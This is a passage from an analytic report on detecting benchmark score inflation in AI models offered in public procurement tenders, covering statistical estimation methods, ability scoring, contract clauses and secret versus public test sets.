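GLM-5.2's log-odds were 1.11 on SWE-bench Verified and −0.34 on PortBench, while Opus 4.8's were 1.91 and 0.43. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed Opus 4.8 by 0.80 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.77 on PortBench, so the apparent inflation of 7.2 points disappears on the log-odds scale. GPT-5.5's log-odds were 1.45 and 1.27, so GLM-5.2's deficit against it grew from 0.34 to 1.60. Inflation relative to GPT-5.5 is still present on this scale, at about 1.3.

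To convert a score's standard error into log-odds, the auditor divides it by *p*(1 − *p*), with everything written as shares. The same calculations for every available reference give these estimates for GLM-5.2:

| Reference model | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.8 ± 7.8 | 0.18 ± 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.2 ± 6.5 | −0.03 ± 0.30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24.1 ± 5.7 | 0.69 ± 0.30 |
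| GPT-5.5 | 30.6 ± 5.9 | 1.27 ± 0.29 |

Log-odds are not necessarily the right scale. PortBench gives partial credit, so its scores are not quite the odds of completing a task. A ministry also experiences errors as wrong answers per hundred, which corresponds to percentage points. But if an estimate is large on one scale and zero on the other, as it is against Opus 4.8, it depends too much on the choice of scale to support an accusation.

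### Why the choice of reference decides the answer

The estimates differ so much because the reference models compare differently on the two benchmarks. Opus 4.8 was 6.1 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17.3 behind it on PortBench, so by the same method its public score looks inflated by 23.4 points relative to GPT-5.5. Adding GLM-5.2's estimated inflation of 7.2 points relative to Opus 4.8 gives the estimate of 30.6 points relative to GPT-5.5.

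GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.8 may all have inflated scores on the public test, or GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at rewriting programs. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores, so it may have had less reason to prepare GPT-5.5 for that test, which would make GPT-5.5 a better reference. These two tests alone can't show which explanation is right.

Using many reference models makes the answer less dependent on any one of them. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, used 20, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random. They sort the reference models' scores on each test and match them by rank, so that the third-best audit score corresponds to the third-best public score. A smooth curve through these pairs predicts a public score, *H*, from any audit score. The estimate is then

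δ = actual public score − H(audit score)

In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the audit, which corresponds to 37% on a harder public benchmark. The model actually scores 72% there, so δ is 35 points. They calculate the uncertainty by repeating the analysis with random resamples of both the tasks and the reference models. They call any gain that fails to carry over "contamination", whatever its cause, so the term includes narrow tuning.

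The method was tested on small models trained on half the questions in a benchmark. The other half was used to measure how much the training had inflated each model's score. The method detected inflation in all but one of the 61 usable models (98%), and the one it missed was inflated by only about 5 points. Its estimates accounted for 94% of the variation in the true effect. The models were deliberately trained on test questions, often heavily, so the method may do less well on subtler preparation.

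The four other models in the CAISI table allow a rough version of the method. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the lowest scores of the four, with an audit score of 43.8% and a public score of 73.6%. GLM-5.2's audit score is slightly lower, so its predicted public score is about 70% to 73%, depending on how the curve is drawn. It scored 75.3%, which is 2 to 5 points higher than predicted, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the prediction depends almost entirely on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had also done worse on CAISI's suite than on the benchmarks its developer selected. If GLM-5.2's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's public scores were equally inflated, this calculation would not detect it.

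An auditor should choose several reference models from different developers before seeing the results, including some close to the bidder's model in ability. An auditor who chose afterwards could make GLM-5.2's score look sound by comparing it with Opus 4.8, or inflated by comparing it with GPT-5.5. Models older than the public benchmark can't have been tuned to it, but they may be too weak to be a useful comparison for a much stronger model.

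Results from many models can also improve a noisy estimate for one of them. reardon and colleagues did this with school tests. Since 2015, a state's NAEP result has typically missed the true two-year change by 0.046 standard deviations. An estimate that combined NAEP with the state test, and moved unusual results towards the average, typically missed by only 0.022. An auditor can adjust inflation estimates in a similar way:

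adjusted estimate = average + [v / (v + standard error²)] × (estimate − average)

Here *v* is the variance of true inflation among comparable models. Suppose, for illustration, that inflation averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 4. An estimate of 7.2 with a standard error of 6.5 would fall to about 4. A ministry with two bidders can't estimate the average or the variance, but a body that audits dozens of models could.

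### Other explanations for a gap

Even a large, precise estimate shows only that one model did unexpectedly well on the public test or unexpectedly badly on the audit. Several things besides inflation can cause this.

The tests may require different skills, since a model can really be better at repairing programs than at rewriting them in another language. Dekoninck and colleagues found an apparent inflation of 36 points for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, when they compared its results on GSM8k with those on MathQA, another mathematics test. They suspected that the difference came from the format, because GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning and MathQA, as they ran it, required an immediate multiple-choice answer.

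To check for this, the auditor can add tests that differ less from the public one. If the model does worse on reworded versions of the public questions, it has probably memorised their wording. If rewording doesn't lower its score but new questions of the same kind do, it has probably learned the particular questions. If the gap appears only on a different benchmark, the cause could be narrow tuning or a real difference in skill, and the buyer has to decide which test is closer to the work. GLM-5.2 has no published result on new SWE-bench-style repairs, so its gap could have any of these causes.

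A ceiling on the public test can make a weaker model look inflated, because it hides part of the stronger reference model's lead. The log-odds calculation assumes a maximum score of 100%, but broken tasks may make a benchmark's real maximum lower. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved every task except the 82 or so that OpenAI found to be flawed would score about 84%, only 3 points more than GPT-5.5 did. If 84% were the real maximum, the log-odds estimate for GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.5 would fall from 1.27 to about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.7, and would no longer be good evidence of inflation.

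The ceiling can't be very firm, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored above 84%. They presumably solved some of the flawed tasks by guessing or from memory. The best check is to rescore every model on only the tasks that passed an audit.

Prompts and tools can favour one model on one test. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. If a developer publishes a helpful prompt for a public benchmark and the auditor has no equivalent for the held-out tasks, the public score will look inflated. The auditor can run both tests with several prompts to see whether the gap persists. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes in how it ran the model. But both were question-and-answer tests, so CAISI could have missed a fault that affected only long agent tasks.

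A token limit can lower a model's score more on one test than on the other. CAISI limited each agent to a weighted total of 1 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. If GLM-5.2 needs more tokens than GPT-5.5 to do the same work, it may run out on PortBench but not on shorter repairs. The auditor should count how many attempts ended at the limit, then double the limit on both tests. If the deficit shrinks, the limit caused at least part of it, though a ministry that pays by the token may still care about that part.

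If the reference model's own public score is inflated, the estimate for the bidder will be too low. This is a serious concern with SWE-bench Verified, because all three models that OpenAI tested had memorized at least some tasks. One check is to test each reference model for inflation against the others. Dekoninck and colleagues did this with their 20 models, all from reputable developers, and found four cases in which a score did not carry over to new questions of the same kind, with estimated inflation of 3 to 8 points. They removed Mistral-7b, which accounted for two of the cases, but kept two suspect Llama models to avoid more false alarms.

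Another approach is to remove suspect tasks instead of suspect models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated check that rates how likely a model is to have memorised each repair. If the check flags a task for any model in the comparison, that task doesn't count towards any model's score. This treats the models equally, but it can miss memorised knowledge that doesn't show in the wording of the repair.

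Auditors may search harder for innocent explanations when a result surprises them or when they like the vendor. reardon and colleagues had a similar worry when they checked whether unrecorded changes to state tests explained large gaps between those tests and NAEP. They mixed in cases with small gaps and reviewed all the documents without knowing which cases were which. They found few changes, all in cases with large gaps. An AI auditor could likewise have a colleague review the setup and records of several models without seeing their scores.

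### How one ability score can hide inflation

CAISI also combines its benchmarks into a single estimate of each model's ability, using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in ConStat.) The probability that the model succeeds is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if two units higher. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which in July 2026 came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 400 points means a tenfold increase in the odds of success.

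In this model, the log-odds of success are θᵢ − δⱼ. The difference between two AI models' log-odds is therefore the same on easy and hard tasks, and averaging over many tasks leaves it roughly unchanged. This is the main argument for calculating relative inflation in log-odds. GLM-5.2's gap of 1.27 against GPT-5.5 departs from the pattern and is equivalent to about 220 points on CAISI's scale.

The formula has no term for inflation. A more complete version would be

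log-odds of success = θᵢ − δⱼ + bᵢⱼ

where *b* is the advantage that model *i* gained by preparing for task *j*. Without that term, the software has to explain the extra successes in some other way, and it may treat them as ability.

Inflation on a single benchmark can easily be diluted in a model's overall score. If a suite has ten equally weighted benchmarks of similar difficulty and a model gains a full unit of log-odds on one of them through memorisation, its overall ability estimate rises by only about a tenth of a unit, or 17 points. In May 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, plus or minus 28, so a shift of that size would have been hard to notice.

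If most of the benchmarks are inflated, the inflation can be mistaken for ability, making a lower score on an uninflated benchmark look like the exception. Eight of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's July table were public. A developer that had prepared for all eight would get a high overall score, and its poor result on PortBench, the ninth, would look like a particular weakness in rewriting programs. If every developer had prepared equally for a benchmark, the software would rate that benchmark as easy.

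The margin of error does not show this, because it reflects only the amount of evidence. When CAISI estimated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, it gave a wider margin than for other models because the estimate came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

An overall score is still useful for following broad progress. CAISI puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that is easier to understand than nine separate results. But an auditor looking for inflation should estimate each model's ability twice, once from public tasks and once from held-out tasks. If a model's public estimate exceeds its held-out estimate by much more than is usual for other models, its results deserve a closer look.

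### Isolating the effect of a tender

None of these comparisons shows whether a purchase caused the inflation. Testing this requires results from before and after vendors learned which benchmark the buyer would use. A rise on a single test, even a rise as steep as the one on SWE-bench Pro, doesn't show how much of the gain comes from improved ability.

Comparing how much public and private scores rise between two tests helps to estimate inflation. In CAISI's May results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 60% on the private PortBench. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and 60.7%, so the public score rose by about 8 points and the private one by about 1. Inflation would produce this pattern, but if the errors for Opus 4.6 were similar to those for Opus 4.8, the difference between the two rises has a standard error of about 6 points, so it may be due to chance. No tender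 was involved, so even a clear result would not show an effect of purchasing.

To isolate the effect of a tender, an auditor needs four tests: the public benchmark that the tender names, a held-out parallel form of it, a similar public benchmark that the tender does not name, and a held-out parallel form of that. The auditor gives all four to the vendor's last model from before the announcement and to the model it offers in its bid. These results are invented:

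| Test | Old model | New model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named benchmark | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| Held-out form of the named benchmark | 68% | 74% | 6 points |
| Similar benchmark, not named | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Held-out form of the similar benchmark | 69% | 73% | 4 points |

The score on the named benchmark rose 6 points more than the score on its held-out form, so it became inflated by 6 points. The score on the other benchmark became inflated by 3 points, even though the tender never mentioned it. If that is what would have happened to the named benchmark anyway, the tender caused the remaining 3:

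inflation caused by the tender = (12 − 6) − (7 − 4) = 3 points

The tender also seems to have produced some real improvement, because scores on the held-out form of the named benchmark rose 2 points more than scores on the other held-out form. An auditor who compared only the two public benchmarks would have found an extra rise of 5 points and might have called all of it inflation.

The final figure combines eight scores, each with chance error. With 500 tasks in each test and scores around 75%, its standard error is about 5.5 points if the eight errors are independent. Both models take the same tasks, however, and if their results on each task have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 3 points, which is still as large as the effect. The auditor would need about four times as many tasks, or results from many bidders, to be reasonably sure that the effect was real.

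The calculation also assumes that, without the tender, inflation would have grown equally on the named benchmark and the similar one. The auditor can test this by giving the same four tests to two or three earlier models from the same vendor. If inflation was already growing faster on the benchmark that the ministry later named, the tender does not explain all of the difference. Scores from developers who did not bid provide another check.

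The old model must date from before the vendor knew the criteria. If vendors help to agree the criteria, as in South Korea's contest, the relevant date is when the discussions began. The old model must also still be available. An open-weight model can be kept indefinitely, but a vendor may withdraw an online service. Testing the service early would expose the held-out tasks to the vendor before the bid. Using separate blocks of tasks for the two dates avoids that exposure but increases chance error.

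Preparation for the named benchmark may also raise scores on the similar one. A vendor that practises on thousands of multiple-choice questions about benefit rules will probably also do better on another multiple-choice test of public administration. Part of the inflation on the similar benchmark would then come from the tender, so the estimate would be too low. A less similar benchmark would be less affected, but its scores would be a poorer guide to how scores on the named benchmark would have changed without the tender.

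The hardest problem is that ministries don't choose benchmarks at random. Officials are likely to pick one that is becoming popular, and its popularity may also be leading developers to start preparing for it. Inflation would then grow faster on the named benchmark even if the tender had no effect. A ministry with several equally suitable benchmarks could solve this by drawing lots to choose which one to name. A single draw would prove little, but if many public bodies did the same and shared their results, an auditor could estimate the effect of purchasing on scores without guessing why each benchmark was chosen.

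## Writing the purchasing rules

An audit changes a purchase only if the tender states beforehand how the results will count. In the invented ministry's case, the outside examiner's fresh tasks can serve as the held-out set. Vendor A then has 84% on the public benchmark and 70% on the held-out set, while Vendor B has 79% and 77%. Three simple rules use these figures differently:

| Rule | Vendor A | Vendor B | Winner |
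|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by public score | 84 | 79 | A |
| Rank by the equal average of both scores | 77 | 78 | B |
| Require at least 75% on the public benchmark, then rank by held-out score | 70 | 77 | B |

Ranking by public score puts the worse system first. Ranking by the average of the public and held-out scores puts the better one first, but by only 1 point, because half of A's extra bias is still in its average. With 500 tasks in each set, that lead has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so A would come out ahead by chance about 30% of the time. On the held-out set alone, B leads by 7 points with a standard error of 2.8, and A would come out ahead less than 1% of the time. Adding the public results therefore makes the decision less reliable, even though it doubles the number of tasks.

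No fixed weighting avoids the problem. If the public score counts for a share *w* of the total, A gets 70 + 14*w* and B gets 77 + 2*w*, so B wins only if *w* is below about 58%. The ministry can't know that figure before it sees the results. A could also win under equal weighting by raising its public score from 84% to 87%.

The last rule uses the public benchmark only to screen out weak bids, so that the ministry doesn't run held-out tests on them. A vendor can still inflate its score to pass the minimum, but that only gets its system into the held-out test, which it can still fail. The minimum has to be low enough for a good system with an uninflated score to pass despite some bad luck. A model whose long-run average is 79% would miss a 75% minimum only about 1% of the time.

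Ranking bidders by held-out score can still select a system that isn't good enough. If the ministry needs 80% of answers to be right, it should also set a minimum held-out score and reserve the right to buy nothing. B's 77% on 500 tasks is just compatible with a true level of 80%, so the tender should state whether bidders that narrowly miss the minimum get a second test. The ministry can then award points for held-out score and price among the bidders that pass.

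### What strong rewards do to the next model

The scoring rule also affects what vendors work on before the next tender. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bigger bonus for a measured task draws more effort to it. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, effort on the unmeasured ones falls. One of their examples is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, while nobody measures curiosity or creative thinking.

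With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus for each unit of measured performance is

bonus = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²D)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. In the denominator, *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and *D* is how quickly extra measured effort becomes more burdensome to the employee. The bonus should therefore be smaller when the measure is noisier.

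If there is no noise, both kinds of effort are worth 1, and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5, half what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If the unmeasured work is instead worth twice as much as the measured work, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a flat wage.

A multiple-choice benchmark on benefit rules measures whether a model can pick the right rule, but not whether it asks for a missing fact or admits that it is unsure. A ministry that gives such a benchmark 60 points out of 100 encourages vendors to work on picking rules at the expense of the other two skills. The ministry can lower the benchmark's weight or measure more of the job. Measuring more is usually better because it rewards vendors for the neglected skills too. The ministry can do this with a held-out test set based on real staff questions.

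The analogy with an employee is loose. Unlike an employee with limited hours, a vendor can hire people and buy computing power. Better general training may also improve the measured and unmeasured abilities together. In that case *k* is negative, and the buyer should reward the score more strongly. So the argument applies mainly to benchmarks whose scores vendors can raise by narrow tuning. A ministry also controls only a small part of the reward for doing well on a famous benchmark, whereas an employer sets the whole bonus. Finally, buyers running a tender mostly choose between systems that already exist, so for a buyer comparing A and B today, a misleading score is a bigger problem than misdirected effort.

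### Rewarding rank on a new test

Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed a different remedy for schools in *Pay for Percentile* (2012). The school system compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who had similar past results, and calculates the percentage of them the pupil outscores at the end of the year. A teacher's bonus depends on an index, which is the average of these percentages. A teacher with only three pupils, who outscored 40%, 55% and 70% of their groups, would have an index of 55.

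In a contest based on rank, only the order of the scores matters, so this year's test doesn't have to be on the same scale as last year's. The test-maker can use entirely new questions and formats each year and has much less reason to repeat the patterns that make coaching possible. Barlevy and Neal showed that, under their model's assumptions, such a contest with the right prizes leads teachers to put the efficient amount of effort into every pupil. Ranks can't show whether pupils as a whole are improving, so Barlevy and Neal would use a separate test with no stakes to measure that.

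For AI purchasing, this supports ranking bidders on fresh tasks at every tender. A ministry that only wants to know which bidder is better also doesn't have to match the new tasks' difficulty to the public benchmark's, which saves work.

A school system has thousands of teachers to compare, however, while a tender may have only two bidders. Coming first out of two reveals little, and two firms can more easily agree not to compete. Barlevy and Neal also matched pupils by their starting points so that a teacher with weak pupils could win, but a ministry wants the best system rather than the most improved one. The winner may also not be good enough, which is another reason for a held-out minimum.

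### What US rules allow

In memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) advises US federal agencies to test proposed AI systems, as far as practicable, to learn what each can and can't do before they choose one. OMB also requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial or public AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. It calls for "clear and specific requirements" as well, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, noted in comments on a later rule. A held-out audit fits the testing advice well, though an agency might also count a vendor's demonstration as a test.

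That later rule concerns testing after the award. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies use, released draft clause 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let the government run automated assessments of a deployed system "at any time using its own benchmarks" and would require the contractor to supply the tools. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose, and the government would not have to disclose its questions or methods.

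GSA's revised draft, published in June, kept the right to test without warning, according to the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The main change to this part would require the government to reveal its benchmarks or methods if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor.

The clause is now in use, although a formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come. In late September GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own buying rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that its official start date was 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned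 to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

The final version still reserves the government's right to run automated assessments for the same purposes. An agency that wants to keep its questions secret should check the final wording on disclosure, since GSA had already changed that part once.

### Terms for the contract

A right to test is of little use if the vendor can learn from the test. GSA's March draft addressed this by classifying the government's benchmarks and test data as government data. Contractors could not use government data to train or improve any model, and they had to delete it when the contract ended and certify the deletion in writing. Their staff could look at it only when strictly necessary, and the system had to log each time they did. These terms make leaks less likely and easier to punish but don't rule them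 out.

The contract should also cover updates. Under the March draft, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. That is enough time to run a test but not to write one, so the buyer needs an unopened block of test questions ready before the contractor announces an update.

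All three versions of the clause also gave the contractor seven days to report a change that made the system's output worse. The final version applies this to any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards, or degrades performance or truthfulness. But the contractor may not know about such a change. According to the Coalition, most contractors use or adapt somebody else's model and often learn of an update only if the developer publishes release notes. The buyer should therefore run its own regular checks and treat the contractor's notices as a supplement.

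The contract needs a rule for what happens when public and held-out scores diverge. Before the award, it is safer to rank bidders by held-out score and ask them to explain a large gap than to penalise any bidder whose public score is far higher. A penalty would punish some vendors for gaps caused by harder audit questions or accidental contamination. It would also be easy to evade. Vendor A could deliberately score 75% on the public benchmark, still pass the minimum, and cut its gap from 14 points to 5.

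After the award, the held-out score should become the baseline. Suppose B scored 77% on 500 tasks and later takes a fresh block of 500. If nothing has changed, it will score more than 5 points lower about 3% of the time. Monthly checks with the same false-alarm rate could have up to a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. A failed routine check should therefore lead to a test on an unopened block before any penalty. If the vendor fails that too, it should get written notice, a fixed time to fix the problem and a final test on different tasks. If it fails the final test, the buyer can cut the price or end the contract.

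GSA's drafts were vague about how long contractors would have to fix faults. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, by the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), describes the June terms on biased AI as effectively giving contractors notice and a chance to fix the fault. But the draft set no minimum time, and the Coalition suggested 30 or 60 days. The final clause lets the government suspend a system at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. Immediate suspension makes sense if a system starts giving people wrong information about their benefits. If a score drops by a few points, a published trigger is fairer and probably cheaper, because vendors will charge more for a contract they might lose without warning.

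A losing bidder should be given reasons for the decision, which Motif complained it did not get in South Korea, and should be able to appeal against the marking as well as the procedure. An independent expert can review the disputed answers in confidence, so the buyer doesn't have to hand over the questions. Close results need the most careful review because fewer errors could change them. B's 7-point lead is 35 tasks out of 500, so the expert would have to find 35 errors against A, or in B's favour, to produce a tie. If the lead were 1 point, five errors would be enough.

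### Public tests, secret tests or both

Public benchmarks have advantages in a tender. Somebody else has already paid to write them. A ministry can use them to compare the bidders' products with products outside the tender and with what other public bodies have bought. A losing bidder can rerun a public benchmark, look for broken questions and challenge the result. The auditor can check its own setup by trying to reproduce the vendor's published score.

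But these advantages depend on openness, which also lets vendors prepare for the test. A secret test makes preparation much harder, though it requires bidders to trust the buyer.

ACT (2026), a trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies, made the small-business case against secret tests in its comments on the June draft. It warned that a company could work hard to meet a requirement and still lose its contract because officials interpreted the requirement differently. The tests could also change with a new administration, or because an official was unhappy with how a company negotiated. ACT expected firms to raise their prices to cover these risks, and some to stay away.

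Even so, ACT accepted that the government has a reason to withhold particular tests from companies that might build a model only to pass them. It asked for a general description of the tests, fixed when the parties sign, with criteria as objective as practicable. This compromise is reasonable because a vendor needs to know a test's purpose much more than its questions. A fixed description could become outdated during a contract of several years, so the buyer might reserve the right to revise it at each renewal.

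Secret tests are easier to defend when the questions have agreed answers. Two officials can usually agree on whether a reply about a benefit rule is correct, but they may never agree on what counts as "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a similar objection to the final clause. She supported testing for bias but wanted requirements that contractors and reasonably well-informed members of the public could understand. Buyers should not use secret tests for criteria they can't explain publicly.

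A tender can combine the two kinds of test by opening things up in stages:

| Stage | What bidders can see | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to bid | The public benchmark and its minimum; the topics, formats, marking rules and minimum for the held-out test; a few sample tasks; the appeal procedure | All the held-out tasks |
| Award | Every bidder's public and held-out scores, with margins of error | Tasks and individual answers, except to the independent reviewer |
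| After appeals | The used tasks, if the ministry can afford new ones | Unopened blocks for testing updates |

The sample tasks should cover every format in the held-out test, so that no bidder loses points because a format is unfamiliar. The samples will help vendors prepare a little, but if the topics and formats match the ministry's real work, much of that preparation should also improve the system the ministry receives.

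### Small vendors and small agencies

Held-out tests may help small vendors because they make it less useful to tune for many public benchmarks and test dozens of versions, which large developers can afford to do. But small firms are less able to absorb the legal and financial risks. ACT noted that they often lack the lawyers to interpret vague requirements. PSC, an association of government contractors, asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens in August comments to GSA (PSC, 2026). After a termination for cause, GSA's final clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the affected order. On a $1 million order, that could still be $250,000, which might ruin a small company.

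A ministry can reduce these burdens by paying for the test runs itself and asking for documents only from bidders that meet the public minimum. A firm that resells another company's model can't promise that the model will never change, but it can agree to pass on any notice of changes it receives and to let the buyer leave without a fee if the system fails a retest. For most small contracts, an easy exit probably protects the buyer better than a large penalty that the vendor couldn't pay.

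Small agencies have the opposite problem, since they may lack the money or skill to test anything. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that many US state and local agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate how well AI systems perform. Its analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of provisions were boilerplate and only 5.3% dealt with transparency.

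A basic audit can be affordable for a typical state contract. The Federation puts the median value at about $1 million, based on more than 600 contracts recorded in 2023. If staff time costs $75 an hour and each task takes an hour and a half to write and check, 295 held-out tasks would cost about $33,000, or 3% of that contract. A set of 1,180 tasks would cost about $133,000, or 13%. A town spending $50,000 could not justify even the smaller set.

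Such a town could share a test with others. American states already let other public bodies buy through contracts that one state has negotiated, and the same arrangement could pay for a common held-out set. The Federation warns that shared contracts can also lock many governments into the same terms. Similarly, one leak would spoil a shared test for everyone, and vendors would have more reason to prepare for it. The test also may not fit any one town's work well, so each town could add 100 questions of its own. These would measure a system's accuracy to within about 8 or 9 percentage points, which is too rough to separate close bidders but enough to show when a system that scores 84% on a public benchmark gets only half the town's questions right.
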